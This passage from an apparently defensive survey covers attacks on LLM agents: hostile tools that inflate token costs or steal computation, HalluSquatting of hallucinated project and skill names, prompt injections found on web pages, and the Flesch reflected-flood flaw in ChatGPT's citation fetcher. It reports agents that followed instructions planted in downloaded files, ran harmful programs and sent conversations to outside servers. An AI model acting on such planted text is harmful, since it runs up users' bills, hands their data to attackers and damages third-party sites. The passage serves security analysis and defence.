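In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions on models from six families, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama-3.3-70B. The hostile tool returned results in the correct format, with extra material and a reason to continue. In the direct version, every result contained padding and a request for another call. Other versions varied the format, spread the loop over several tools, asked for long answers, or returned small results at first and larger ones later.

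The most striking figure is a factor of 14,293, from a direct attack on Mistral Large. It is the total input over the session divided by the input of the first call. In the terms used above, the factor is

N + N(N−1)/2 · T/P,

so it depends heavily on how short the starting context is. The forty-call example has a factor of 430. If P were 100 tokens instead of 2,000, the factor would jump to 7,840, while the cost would fall from $2.58 to $2.35. Harmless sessions can have high factors as well, and one with GPT-4o reached 209.

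At list prices, attack sessions cost an average of 82 cents and a maximum of $3.40, compared with an average of 1.4 cents and a maximum of 2.5 cents for harmless sessions. The direct attack had the highest average, at $1.43. These figures cover the 69 attack sessions and nine harmless ones for which the researchers had a price. They don't include caching discounts, and the harmless sessions involved a different task, which may account for some of the gap.

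A third comparison used matched workflows with four turns and four tool calls each. With caching taken into account, the direct attack cost only 1.25 times as much as the harmless version on models hosted by Groq and 1.31 times as much on Mistral's. The attack that starts with small results cost 0.88 and 1.00 times as much, so it added no cost over four turns. Each of these figures comes from five sessions.

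The results are compatible because each comparison includes a different part of the cost. The matched workflows make the same number of calls, and the harmless version also carries its results forward, so the ratio between them reflects little more than the padding. That ratio excludes the extra calls, which are the main reason a long attack becomes expensive. The factor of 14,293 includes them, but it also counts all the legitimate work after the first call as part of the attack.

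Other results from the experiment also link the factor to the number of calls. Across 24 combinations of model and attack, the average factor rose with the average number of turns, with a correlation of 0.79. All nine direct attacks on Llama-3.3-70B ended within two turns, with an average factor of 23. The version that started small kept the same model working longer and averaged 386.

Anyone setting a budget should therefore multiply the dollar cost per session by the number of sessions an attacker could affect. At the average costs above, a thousand sessions would cost $820 under attack and $14 otherwise. The $3.40 maximum should not be used as a worst case, because it depends on the experiment's turn limit, which the researchers' records for the main experiment do not include. Operators can get a better estimate by putting their own call limit, result size and prices into the formula.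 The matched ratio of 1.2 to 1.3 matters mainly for systems that already stop after about four calls.

*SkillBloat* (2026) found costs of a similar size with a different method, rewriting programming agents' skills so that the agents wasted tokens while still appearing to finish the task. On one extremely simple task, the cost of running Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from $0.21 to $5.41. At a few dollars per task, serious damage requires many affected sessions or a loop that nobody stops.

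### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

Repeated results cause most of the growth, so an obvious remedy is to delete them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks in which an agent collected data in three tool steps and then processed it, for example by adding up or sorting the values. The host either kept every result, replaced older results with a short note that they had been removed, or replaced them with a summary of the facts. The researchers planned 144 sessions in total, using one model hosted by Groq and one from Mistral.

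In half of the sessions, each new result repeated the facts collected so far, so the agent could manage without the older results. Keeping all results cost 22% more than deleting old ones on Groq and 36% more on Mistral. It cost 21% more than compressing them on Groq and 30% more on Mistral. Input tokens differed by 38% between keeping and deleting on Groq. The price difference was smaller because cached tokens are cheaper and the price also includes output.

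In the other half of the tasks, each result contained a record that the agent needed at the end. When the host deleted old results, the agent completed only 2 of these 12 tasks with each provider. With compression, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other, about as many as when the host kept everything.

Compression looks like the best choice in a test that favored it. The host wrote the summaries by fixed rules, without another model call, from data whose format it knew. Deciding which facts will matter later is much harder with a web page or a long email. The sessions were also so short that the typical saving was about a hundredth of a cent. The formula suggests a much larger saving in a long run, though the agent would also have more old facts to lose. Compression does not limit the number of calls, and the researchers combine it with four host-side controls that do.

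### Denial of wallet

Security researchers worried about attacks on a victim's budget before language-model agents were common. In serverless computing, a developer uploads a small program, and a cloud company runs it whenever a request arrives and bills for the running time. If enough requests arrive to slow down or crash an ordinary server, the serverless platform starts more copies of the program, so the service stays up and its owner gets a larger bill.

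*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defines the attack as the deliberate, mass and continual triggering of serverless functions until the victim's money runs out. It cites an OWASP report on serverless security as one of the earliest published uses of the term. Nobody had publicly recorded such an attack at the time, so the paper works out how one might happen, including a slow version in which "leeches" send requests for a long time at a rate too low to trigger a firewall's limits. A rival could use this to make a start-up believe it had many new customers, then stop once the start-up had spent money on serving them.

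The term now also covers agents that run up charges through repeated calls. This favors the attacker more than the serverless version, in which the attacker has to send the requests or find other machines to do it. With an agent, a single planted text or hostile tool can cause many calls, all sent by the victim's own host.

Kelly and colleagues also noticed that limits on running time or request rates can turn denial of wallet back into denial of service, because they stop the bill from growing but also make legitimate requests fail. An agent's operator faces the same problem with quotas. If all users of an application share one daily token allowance, a few long loops can use it up, and everyone else has to wait until the next day even though the bill stayed within budget.

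### Slower service on shared hardware

Long runs can also harm people who do not share the victim's account or budget. While a model writes, its server stores intermediate results for every token in the context so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token. This store, called the key-value cache, is normally in the graphics processor's memory, alongside the model.

Memory use grows with the length of the conversation. A typical open model with 70 billion parameters has 80 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes per number. Each token therefore takes up about 0.33 megabytes, and a conversation of 80,000 tokens takes up 26 gigabytes. A server that could handle dozens of short conversations at once may have room for only a few of that length. Other requests then have to wait, or the server discards stored results and has to recompute them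 later.

This explains the slowdown in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, where the attacks also multiplied energy use per request by 100 to 560. Whoever runs the hardware pays for that energy, which does not appear on the bill of a customer who pays by the token.

### Computation stolen for someone else

In the attacks described so far, the attacker gains nothing directly from the victim's loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeechHijack*, studied a hostile tool that uses the victim's model to do work for the attacker. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* describes the older, more usual form of this crime, in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. LeechHijack requires no intrusion because the user installs the tool.

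The tool usually works as advertised. On some calls, it stores the real result, fetches a question from the attacker's server and returns that instead. The agent treats the question as part of the task and answers it. When the agent next calls the tool, the tool sends the answer to the attacker and returns the stored result, and the user's task continues.

The researchers tested this with four models and three agent frameworks. The users' tasks came from two sets of difficult questions, and the attacker's questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. A stolen answer used an average of 18.6% as many tokens as a normal request and added about 3 seconds, or 3.3%, to the running time. Token use varies so much between ordinary runs that, on browser tasks, the attacker could insert up to eight questions before the total left the normal range. Accuracy on the users' own tasks rose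 in some groups and fell in others.

DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 77% of the stolen questions correctly across the frameworks, compared with 87% in its developer's own tests. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered only 44% correctly, compared with 83% normally. Two scanners that check the code of MCP tools did not distinguish the hostile tool from a harmless one. A language model that read the complete logs afterward caught 96% of the attacks in one single-agent setup, but only 39% in one where several agents worked together.

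The theft is inefficient, however. A stolen answer generally used more than 6,000 tokens, largely because the model had to read the victim's context along with the question. At $3 per million tokens, the victim loses about 2 cents, and the attacker gets an exam answer that would cost far less to buy directly. The researchers suggest sending the same question to several victims and comparing the answers, which would improve quality but waste even more tokens per answer. A tool would need very many users before the theft was worth the trouble.

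### Who bears the loss

The same loop can cost different people money depending on how the victim pays for the model.

| How the victim gets the model | Who pays for the extra computation | Other likely losses |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | The model provider | The user's time and usage allowance |
| Metered access | The account holder, usually the application's operator | Any quota that users share |
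| Self-hosted model | The operator, through electricity, hardware or rent | Speed for others on the same machines |

A subscription protects the user from a surprise bill only while its price is fixed. If the user has agreed to buy extra credits when the allowance runs out, repeated calls after that point add to the bill. An operator who sells a flat-rate service but buys model access by the token is in the worst position, because costs rise while income stays the same. The operator may also pay for the search engine or database that the agent calls.

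With a self-hosted model, the hardware is often already paid for, so the immediate loss is capacity. The operator also pays more if it rents machines and has set the system to add more under load, as a serverless platform does. The developer of the agent framework doesn't normally pay in any of these arrangements. Khan makes this point about frameworks that lack spending limits, where the deployer pays for the framework's shortcoming.

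### Bills that people have actually received

Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets, from the public issue trackers of 21 projects between 2023 and 2026. The faults included retry loops and contexts that grew without limit. The largest loss was about $2,150. Developers often fixed the faults within days, but Khan found no case in which they had prevented an overrun before any user paid for it. He searched specifically for complaints about cost, so the collection shows that the problem recurs in many projects but can't show how common it is.

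Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* that an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, head of the billing company Maxio, wasted that amount over one weekend. Churchill (2026) explains in *The token wallet that refilled itself* that the prepaid balance did not stop the spending because Jenkins had set the account to charge his card another $1,000 whenever the balance reached zero.

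Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, reports a far larger bill. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives the details and credits the case to *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security company. A financial firm was using an agent to correct anomalies in its accounts. When the agent came upon a corrupted empty value, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to repair it. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and disrupted live business transactions, causing a partial outage. No attacker was involved. The calls averaged about $3 each, far more than the 12 cents for the fortieth call in the worked example. At $3 per million tokens, a call would need roughly a million input tokens to cost that much, so the total probably includes expensive services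 other than the model.

Attackers run up even larger bills by stealing the credentials for a company's model account and using or reselling the access, a practice known as LLMjacking. This is simpler than misusing a plugin because the thieves call the model directly and don't need prompt injection. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims have lost hundreds of thousands of dollars this way. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports charges of over $100,000 in a day and bills of up to $1 million. Smaller customers are also at risk. An Australian consultant was billed about $18,400 after someone found an exposed key and sent more than 60,000 requests overnight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*.

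In the published accounts, none of these bills came from an attacker who made an agent repeat tool calls. One likely reason is that an attacker can sell stolen access but gains nothing from a loop except the victim's loss. Some attacks may also have been mistaken for faults. An agent stuck on a bad record can leave logs very similar to those of an agent following a malicious tool, and an operator who has just stopped an expensive loop may not check whether someone caused it.

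## How an attacker gets a tool to open a chosen address

A fetching tool opens whatever address the tool call contains, and the host often can't determine where the model got it. The address may come from the user, a search result, a web page or the model's own guess. An attacker who influences any of these can send the tool to an attacker-controlled address, where they run the server or write the content and so decide what the model reads next. They can also send it to an address they don't control, such as a victim's website.

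### Addresses from plugins, users and pages

Some plugins let the caller choose the source of their data. OWASP's weather plugin does this by accepting a base address, the first part of a web address. The safest fix is to write the weather service's address into the plugin's code and accept only a place name from the model. OWASP recommends separate inputs of this kind, with checks on their type and range. A plugin that exists to open arbitrary pages has to accept addresses, so its operator can only restrict which addresses it may connect to.

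Users also paste links into their requests, including links from strangers. Such a link can carry an attack even if it leads to a trustworthy site. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists HashJack, a technique in which the attacker adds instructions after the # sign in a legitimate address. Browsers use that part to jump to a place on the page and don't send it to the website, so the site's owner can't see or filter the instructions. The model may still read them if the host puts the full address in its context.

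A fetched page can contain an instruction to open another one. Some site owners provide a file called llms.txt to guide AI readers around their sites. Common Crawl, an organization that archives large parts of the public web, reports in *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) that one such file instructed the reader to act like a dog and to fetch a second file before continuing. An attacker doesn't always need an instruction, because an agent researching a question already follows links that look promising.

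Many chat programs automatically fetch a link to show a preview with the page's title, description and picture. If a model writes a link in its answer and the program previews it, the program sends the request without a tool call, so a host that records only tool calls won't record it. The preview text can also carry a prompt injection into the model's context.

A server can answer a request with a redirect to another address, which most programs open automatically. An address that passed a safety check can therefore lead to one that was not checked. Refusing all redirects would break many ordinary sites. When Common Crawl requested llms.txt files and their longer variants in July 2026, about 7% of roughly 6.6 million requests led to a redirect. A host therefore has to check every new address in the chain.

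Even then, the checker and the agent may receive different pages, because programs usually identify themselves when they request a page and a server can choose its reply accordingly. *The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) reports a demonstration by the security company SPLX in which a one-line check was enough to serve made-up content to AI crawlers, which repeated it as fact.

Attackers can also try to get their pages in front of an agent through search. Unit 42 found a site impersonating a betting company, with footer text that described the site to AI readers as the only trusted source. If a search assistant accepts such a claim, it may recommend the site to a person or pass the address to another tool.

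### Names that models invent

Sometimes the model has to supply part of the address itself. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clone (download a copy of) the software project "librepods" from GitHub, a site where developers publish code. The address also needs the name of the project's owner, which the user probably doesn't know. If the model doesn't have the name and doesn't look it up, it may make up a plausible one. Anyone who has registered that name on GitHub can then decide what the agent downloads.

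Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call this attack HalluSquatting in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. The attacker chooses a currently popular project, asks several models many times for the command to download it, and counts how often each owner's name appears in the answers. The attacker then averages the counts across models to find which wrong name would receive the most requests when the victim's model is unknown. The attacker registers that name, publishes a project with hostile instructions under it and waits for requests, without having to contact any victim.

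The researchers first tested six models on their own, asking each model 100 times about each of 15 projects. The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about ten popular projects created in 2025, and in 0.9% of answers about five famous projects from 2013 to 2018. The new projects were probably missing from the models' training data. Newly popular projects are good targets because many people request them and models usually name the wrong owner. SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* gives a maximum of 85% for repositories. That figure comes from the paper's abstract and is lower than the average in the paper's main experiment.

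Many of the wrong names are useless to an attacker. Depending on the model, 34% to 64% of the addresses named an existing GitHub account with no connection to the project. Others contained placeholders such as "username". Only 27% of the answers about new projects named an owner that an attacker could register, and this figure is a better measure of the attacker's opportunity than 92.4%. It ranged from 2.8% to 58% across projects. Attackers may not need to query a model to find a name to register, because all six models sometimes used the project's name as the owner's name. For librepods, five of the six did so in at least 76% of answers.

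In a finished product, the error rate depends mainly on whether the agent searches the web first. Spira and colleagues ran 1,500 tests with various wordings in Cursor CLI, a command-line coding agent. When the agent had searched, 93.4% of the addresses were correct, compared with only 4 of 442 when it had not.

Models differed in how often they searched. In a separate Cursor CLI test with the ten new projects, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and made no errors in 155 usable runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% and was wrong in 71.5%. The user's wording also affected how often a model searched. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when the user told it to clone a project, but in only 2% when the user asked it to print the command for cloning. Searching can also fail when projects have similar names. For one such project, Gemini searched every time and was still wrong in 55% of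 runs.

The researchers found a related problem on ClawHub, a marketplace for the skills that OpenClaw and similar agents use. Each skill has a display name and a separate identifier, and the agent has to work out the identifier from the name. When they asked for "skill vetter", one of the most popular skills, OpenClaw dropped the word "skill" and looked for "vetter", an identifier nobody had registered, in 38 of 40 trials across four models.

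Across 14 skills, OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled on an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 trials (90.7%). The researchers picked skills whose names were likely to cause this error, so the rate does not apply to all of ClawHub's more than 56,000 skills. If someone has already registered the identifier, an attacker can try to outrank the real skill in ClawHub's search by writing a description that closely matches the request. Three skills documented in Chinese did not appear in the first ten results for an English request, which would make them easy to displace.

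### From one download to a botnet

Spira and colleagues then tested whether an agent would also follow hostile instructions in what it had downloaded. Some of these instructions led the agent to run a harmful program, and others led it to misuse its tools, for example by sending the conversation to the researchers' server. The researchers asked the coding assistants for librepods and the personal assistants for a skill. The last column gives the share of all trials in which both the download and the harmful action succeeded.

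| Product | Model | Downloaded the false copy | Whole attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 Codex | 7 of 20 with each | 20% to 25% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 20% to 35% |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 to 10 of 10 | 40% to 100% |
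| ZeroClaw and NanoClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

Some coding assistants read the project's introductory file right after downloading it and followed the instructions there. Others did so only after a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project. GPT-5.4 Codex had the lowest result for OpenClaw and was the only model that fully inspected a skill's program files and sometimes refused to run them.

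The researchers ran these trials on their own machines. The botnet in the paper's title, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control, is a projection. Its size would depend on how many people request a project by name alone, how often their agents skip the search and how long the false copy stays online. An attacker could use a botnet to flood websites or mine cryptocurrency, but the researchers did neither.

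The experiments also did not test whether GitHub or ClawHub would have detected malicious uploads. According to the paper's ethics section, the public copies were harmless and the researchers added the hostile files locally, but according to its description of the GitHub experiment, they briefly placed hostile files in the registered project. Spira and colleagues cite other research in which simple techniques got past scanners for malicious uploads, and the discovery of 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. A malicious upload might therefore stay online for some unknown length of time.

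Most of the companies that replied did not accept responsibility for fixing the flaw. GitHub said that registering an available name is normal behavior and that the risk comes from the models and agents. OpenClaw said that a user who installs a skill has chosen to trust it. Anthropic excluded the report from its reward program because it concerned invented names in other companies' products. ClawHub agreed that such names are a risk and said it was considering reserving the most dangerous ones. The experiments suggest that the most effective fix would be for agents to look up a project before downloading it, a change the agents' developers would have to make.

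Some evidence comes from strangers' computers, though in that case the wrong names came from documentation. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes a report about researchers who examined 8,265 llms.txt files and longer variants on the sites of large companies and defense contractors. In 120 of the files, the researchers found references to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of these names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when a machine ran them.

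The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Records from the machines showed that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved. No prompt injection was necessary, because the company's own documentation included the instruction to install the package. Although a few dozen installations are far from a botnet, the result supports the weakest step in the HalluSquatting argument, that agents in real companies will run code from a name a stranger has just claimed.

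Models also invent whole web domains. Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting* asked two small models 685,339 questions about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million different addresses, of which 37% did not work. Unit 42 estimates that attackers could register about 250,000 of the domains in these addresses. That estimate is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, in which only about 87,600 of the addresses had an entirely invented domain.

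Criminals later registered several of the domains for phishing sites, one 23 days after the models produced the name and another 51 days after. Unit 42 treats this as evidence that attackers already exploit invented names. But the phishing sites were aimed at people, and criminals have long chosen domains that look like a brand's own. In another case, the criminal had registered the name 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. The cases show that models and criminals can produce the same plausible names, but not that the criminals got them from a model or that any agent visited the sites.

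### Replies that exhaust the reader

Once a tool opens an attacker-controlled address, the server's reply can tie up or crash the program that fetches pages. Most of these attacks don't require the model to follow any instructions.

| Reply | What it uses up | Ordinary limit |
|---|---|---|
| Endless stream of text | Connection time, then memory or disk | Maximum size and a deadline for the whole reply |
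| Oversized file | Bandwidth, memory or disk | Maximum size |
| Highly compressed file | Memory, disk and processor time during unpacking | Maximum size after unpacking |
| Very slow reply | Connections and worker processes | Deadline for the whole reply |
| Chain of redirects | Time and connections | Maximum number of redirects |
| Links to ever more pages | Model calls and tokens | Maximum number of fetches per task |

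A size limit works only if the tool counts the data as they arrive, because a server can report a false size or none. A time limit can't replace a size limit on a fast connection, as the 300-megabyte downloads in Luo and colleagues' study show.

An attacker can get around a limit on download size by compressing the file. The common gzip format can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a 10-megabyte file may unpack to 10 gigabytes. The program has to measure the output as it unpacks the file and stop when the output gets too large.

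A common kind of timeout ends a connection only if nothing arrives for a certain time. A server that sends one character every few seconds never triggers it, and enough such connections can occupy every worker process a host has. Redirects can also lengthen the wait. If a program allows 20 redirects and gives each new server 30 seconds, a single tool call can take 10 minutes. A deadline for the entire call limits both kinds of delay.

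Pages that keep linking to more pages get past all of these limits, because each page can be small, valid and quick to load. As with the endless lists of results described earlier, only a limit on the whole task will stop the agent.

Some endless streams are also legitimate, such as internet radio. Common Crawl cuts off each reply at 5 mebibytes, slightly more than 5 million bytes. That limit is reasonable for an archive but too high for a language model. At about four characters per token, that much text is about 1.3 million tokens and costs nearly $4 to read once at an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens. A host therefore needs a second, much lower limit on how much of a page it passes to the model.

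### What Google found on the public web

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, a survey of prompt injections on ordinary web pages. Its researchers used Common Crawl's archive, which adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages each month. They first searched for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote the same phrases. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to classify the purpose of each text and check whether it fitted the rest of the page. Finally, people reviewed the results.

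Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business or attempts to keep AI agents away. In the last group, Google found text meant to lure AI agents to a separate page that returned an endless stream of text. Google suggests the owner may have wanted to waste the agent's resources or cause a timeout. The page is a real example of both an attacker-controlled address and an endless reply, but Google does not report whether any agent opened it.

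A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete files. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between the snapshots of November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the rise may represent only a few extra pages. Most of the authors seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and Google did not see significant use of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. It expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated.

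The survey probably missed some attacks. Its phrase search finds only familiar wording, and the archive it searched, Common Crawl, lacks most social media. Common Crawl also skips sites whose owners ask crawlers to stay away, and those owners have the most reason to set traps for crawlers. A server that recognizes AI agents can show them an injection that it never sends to Common Crawl's crawler.

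Common Crawl's own study found even fewer serious cases in files written for AI readers. Of 584,107 llms.txt files, ten matched its patterns for severe injections, and only four of those were genuine. Technically skilled people wrote all four, including the file with the dog, to make a point.

Unit 42's March study sounds more alarming. It concludes that attackers are "actively weaponizing" web-based injection, and its examples include a page with a command that would crash a computer by starting ever more processes. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted to achieve, so it rates that command as critical and a request to repeat a word thousands of times as low. Its most elaborate example is a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to win an automated reviewer's approval, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working ad-checking system. Both studies are good evidence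 that people are trying such attacks, but neither measures how often they work.

### The site owner's case for traps

The owner of the endless page may not think of it as an attack. Site owners pay for the traffic that crawlers cause, and an AI system that summarizes a page may send no visitors in return. Owners usually refuse crawlers with a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers should avoid, but a crawler can ignore it. About 3% of the llms.txt files in Common Crawl's study contained rate limits, which crawlers don't have to follow either.

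A site owner can reasonably argue that a trap helps enforce such requests. If the trap is in a part of the site that robots.txt disallows, the only crawlers that reach it are those that ignore the file. Their operators lose time and money, but they can disconnect at any time. Unit 42 rates benign anti-scraping text at its lowest severity level, and Google keeps attempts to deter AI agents separate from its malicious categories.

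This argument holds only if every visitor the trap catches had fair warning. An injection that lures AI readers to an endless page can also catch an assistant that opened the site once to check the opening hours for its user. The user then waits for an answer, and the assistant's operator pays for the extra computing time.

Site owners also make mistakes about what they have forbidden. Common Crawl found 32 llms.txt files that listed its crawler as denied. It could check robots.txt on 31 of the sites, and none blocked the crawler in that file. A trap on one of these sites could catch a crawler that had obeyed robots.txt.

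Showing the trap only to crawlers that identify themselves would spare ordinary visitors but miss crawlers disguised as browsers. A very slow reply uses less of the owner's bandwidth than an endless stream, but a crawler with a strict time limit will escape either one.

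## Floods of requests against other people's websites

Crawlers overload sites as a side effect of collecting pages, but an attacker can also use a fetching tool to overload a website deliberately. In a reflected flood, the attacker sends a small request to someone else's service, which then sends far more traffic to the victim. The victim's logs show traffic from a reputable company's servers and no trace of the attacker.

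The 2015 survey *Amplification and DRDoS Attack Defense* describes the older form of this attack. The attacker sends requests to many servers with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. With a web fetcher, the attacker doesn't need to forge the sender. The attacker gives the fetcher an address on the victim's site, and the fetcher opens an ordinary connection to it. The victim's server then sends back the pages, which takes more resources than requesting them, and the site can run out of outgoing bandwidth, connections or processing power.

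### The Flesch advisory

In January 2025, the German security researcher Benjamin Flesch published an advisory about a service that ChatGPT uses to collect details about web pages it cites. The AI Incident Database's *Report 4541* (2025) reproduces the advisory in full. ChatGPT can send the service links to these pages, and the service opens each one. Anyone could also send it a list of links without logging in, according to *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* (2025) by Qrator, a company that sells protection against floods of requests.

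The service set no maximum number of links, so one request could contain thousands, and it did not check whether several led to the same page. It then opened them all at about the same time, with no limit on connections to a single site.

The attacker sent the links straight to the service, which opened them as designed, so the attack needed no prompt injection. Flesch separately found that the service was vulnerable to prompt injection. When he put an instruction in the list in place of a link, the service responded with the opening words of the US Constitution.

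Flesch's published demonstration used 50 links that pointed to his own website. The site's log records requests from several OpenAI addresses within the same second. This proves that the mechanism works, but most websites could handle 50 requests. The larger figures come from Flesch's statements. In a forum comment under the name bflesch, he wrote that a single request could trigger 5,000, and Qrator quotes a report in The Register of "20 to 5,000 or more requests" every second. The figure of 5,000 is plausible because the list of links had no cap, but he published no log of a test that large.

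News reports gave the flaw a severity of 8.6 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scoring system, without naming who had assigned it. The score appears to be Flesch's own, because the advisory links it to a public calculator with his ratings filled in. He rated the flaw as easy to exploit over the network, with a high impact on availability and none on confidentiality. He also marked the harm as falling on a system other than the flawed one, which raised the score from 7.5 to 8.6. BeyondMachines' *Flaw in ChatGPT API enables reflective DDoS attacks* lists no CVE number for the flaw.

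Flesch tried to report the flaw through OpenAI's bug-reporting program, its security and privacy mailboxes, its support staff and its public code repositories. He also wrote to Microsoft, whose cloud the crawler ran on, and to Cloudflare, which handled traffic to ChatGPT. His reports received automated replies, were closed or went unanswered. On January 10, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had fixed or acknowledged the flaw.

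CyberScoop's *‘Severe’ bug in ChatGPT’s API could be used to DDoS websites* reports an update from Flesch that OpenAI then disabled the service. Qrator dates this to late January, after the press had reported the story. None of these accounts gives an exact day or includes a statement from OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the company later rebuilt the service with better limits. Flesch had recommended capping the number of links, filtering out duplicates and adding rate limits, according to SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT API vulnerability could enable large-scale DDoS attacks, security researcher warns* (2025).

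### How much traffic a list of links can cause

Suppose an attacker sends 5,000 links of 50 bytes each, or 250 kilobytes in all, and the fetcher downloads a 100-kilobyte page from the victim's site for each link. The victim sends 500 megabytes, 2,000 times the size of the attacker's list. If the fetcher finishes in 10 seconds, the victim has to send 400 megabits per second, more than many small sites can manage.

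The factor of 2,000 is the size of the page divided by the length of the link, so it does not depend on the number of links. A longer list makes the flood bigger, but the attacker has to send proportionately more. The table shows how some common safeguards would change the example.

| Safeguard in the fetcher | Requests to the victim | Data the victim sends | Amplification over the list's size |
|---|---|---|---|
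| None | 5,000 in a burst | 500 MB | 2,000 |
| Cache, with 5,000 identical links | 1 | 100 KB | 0.4 |
| Cache, with every link slightly different | 5,000 in a burst | 500 MB | 2,000 |
| Cut-off after 10 KB of each page | 5,000 in a burst | 50 MB | 200 |
| Maximum of 20 links per list | 20 | 2 MB | 2,000 |
| One request per second to any one site | 5,000 over 83 minutes | 500 MB | 2,000 |

A cache stores the first copy of a page and reuses it, which stops an attacker who repeats the same link. But many websites ignore extra text at the end of an address and return the same page. If the cache compares whole addresses, an attacker can add a different number to each link so that every request reaches the website.

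Stopping each download early reduces the data sent but not the number of requests. If the victim's server has to search a database to build each page, it has done most of the work before it sends any data. The cut-off also has to be low to save much data. Flesch reported that OpenAI's crawler downloaded up to 10 megabytes per link. At that limit, 5,000 links to a large file would draw 50 gigabytes, or 200,000 times the size of the list of links.

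A cap of 20 links does not change the amplification, but the attacker has to send 250 lists to cause the same flood, which gives the provider a chance to notice and block the sender. The rate limit is the only safeguard in the table that protects the victim even when the attacker varies the links and sends many lists. It works only if all the provider's fetching machines share it. At one request per second, the victim sends 0.8 megabits per second, which almost any server can handle.

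Other web attacks have reached higher factors. *CDN Tsunami* (2026) studies content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to visitors. It cites an earlier attack with a factor of up to 43,000 and reports up to 350 for its own. The baselines differ, so the attacks can't be ranked by danger using these numbers. The study also notes that the earlier attacks typically depended on particular settings or files on the victim's side, whereas a list of links requires only a public page of ordinary size.

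### Earlier services that fetched on command

In 2012, a user of Amazon's cloud storage accidentally caused such a flood against his own account. He had put links to about 250 gigabytes of his stored images in a Google spreadsheet, with a formula that displayed each image as a thumbnail. Google's fetcher downloaded every image again every hour. By the time he found the cause, his storage had sent 8.8 terabytes. His bill, normally around $100 a month, included $1,065 for bandwidth. Amazon refunded the charges.

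He concluded that each of Google's decisions had been reasonable. The spreadsheet was private, so Google did not keep copies of the images. The fetcher ignored robots.txt because it was acting for a user. Google usually limited its request rate to a website, but a limit seemed unnecessary for Amazon's storage domain because it was so large. An attacker could have used the same spreadsheet formula with links to someone else's files, and after a single setup the downloads would have repeated every hour.

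His bill works out to about 12 cents per gigabyte. At that price, the 500 megabytes from the single list in the example would cost the victim 6 cents. One list every second would cost about $218 an hour.

Two years later, the researcher Chaman Thapa found a similar problem in Facebook Notes, a feature for writing long posts with pictures. Facebook normally downloaded a picture once and stored it, but changing a number at the end of the address made it download the same file again. A note could contain more than 1,000 such links, and Facebook opened them all whenever someone viewed the note. Thapa flooded his own server with 400 megabits per second, according to The Hacker News' *DDoS Websites Using Facebook Servers* (2014). Radware's *A Flaw Worth Fixing* reports 900 megabits per second in one test. *Using Google, Facebook (and others?) to DDoS any websites* reports that more than 100 Facebook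 servers took part at once.

Facebook decided not to fix this. It told Thapa that it saw no way to stop attacks on small sites without making the feature much worse for everyone. The argument has merit, because a normal page can contain many pictures from one website. It would be weaker for ChatGPT's citation service, since few answers need thousands of sources from one site.

Criminals have used fetch-on-command floods. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), a study of services that carry out attacks for paying customers, found that some offered floods sent through other people's WordPress and Joomla websites. Customers still usually chose older reflection attacks, which used forged addresses.

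### What agents add

An agent that opens pages one at a time is less effective for flooding a website than a service like the one Flesch found, because it usually needs a model call before each fetch. At the illustrative prices used earlier, 5,000 fetches in runs of forty would cost about $320, or $46 with caching. The agent's operator would pay this, but the requests would still arrive too slowly to overwhelm most sites. A tool that accepts a list of addresses removes this limit on speed, because one model call can start thousands of fetches.

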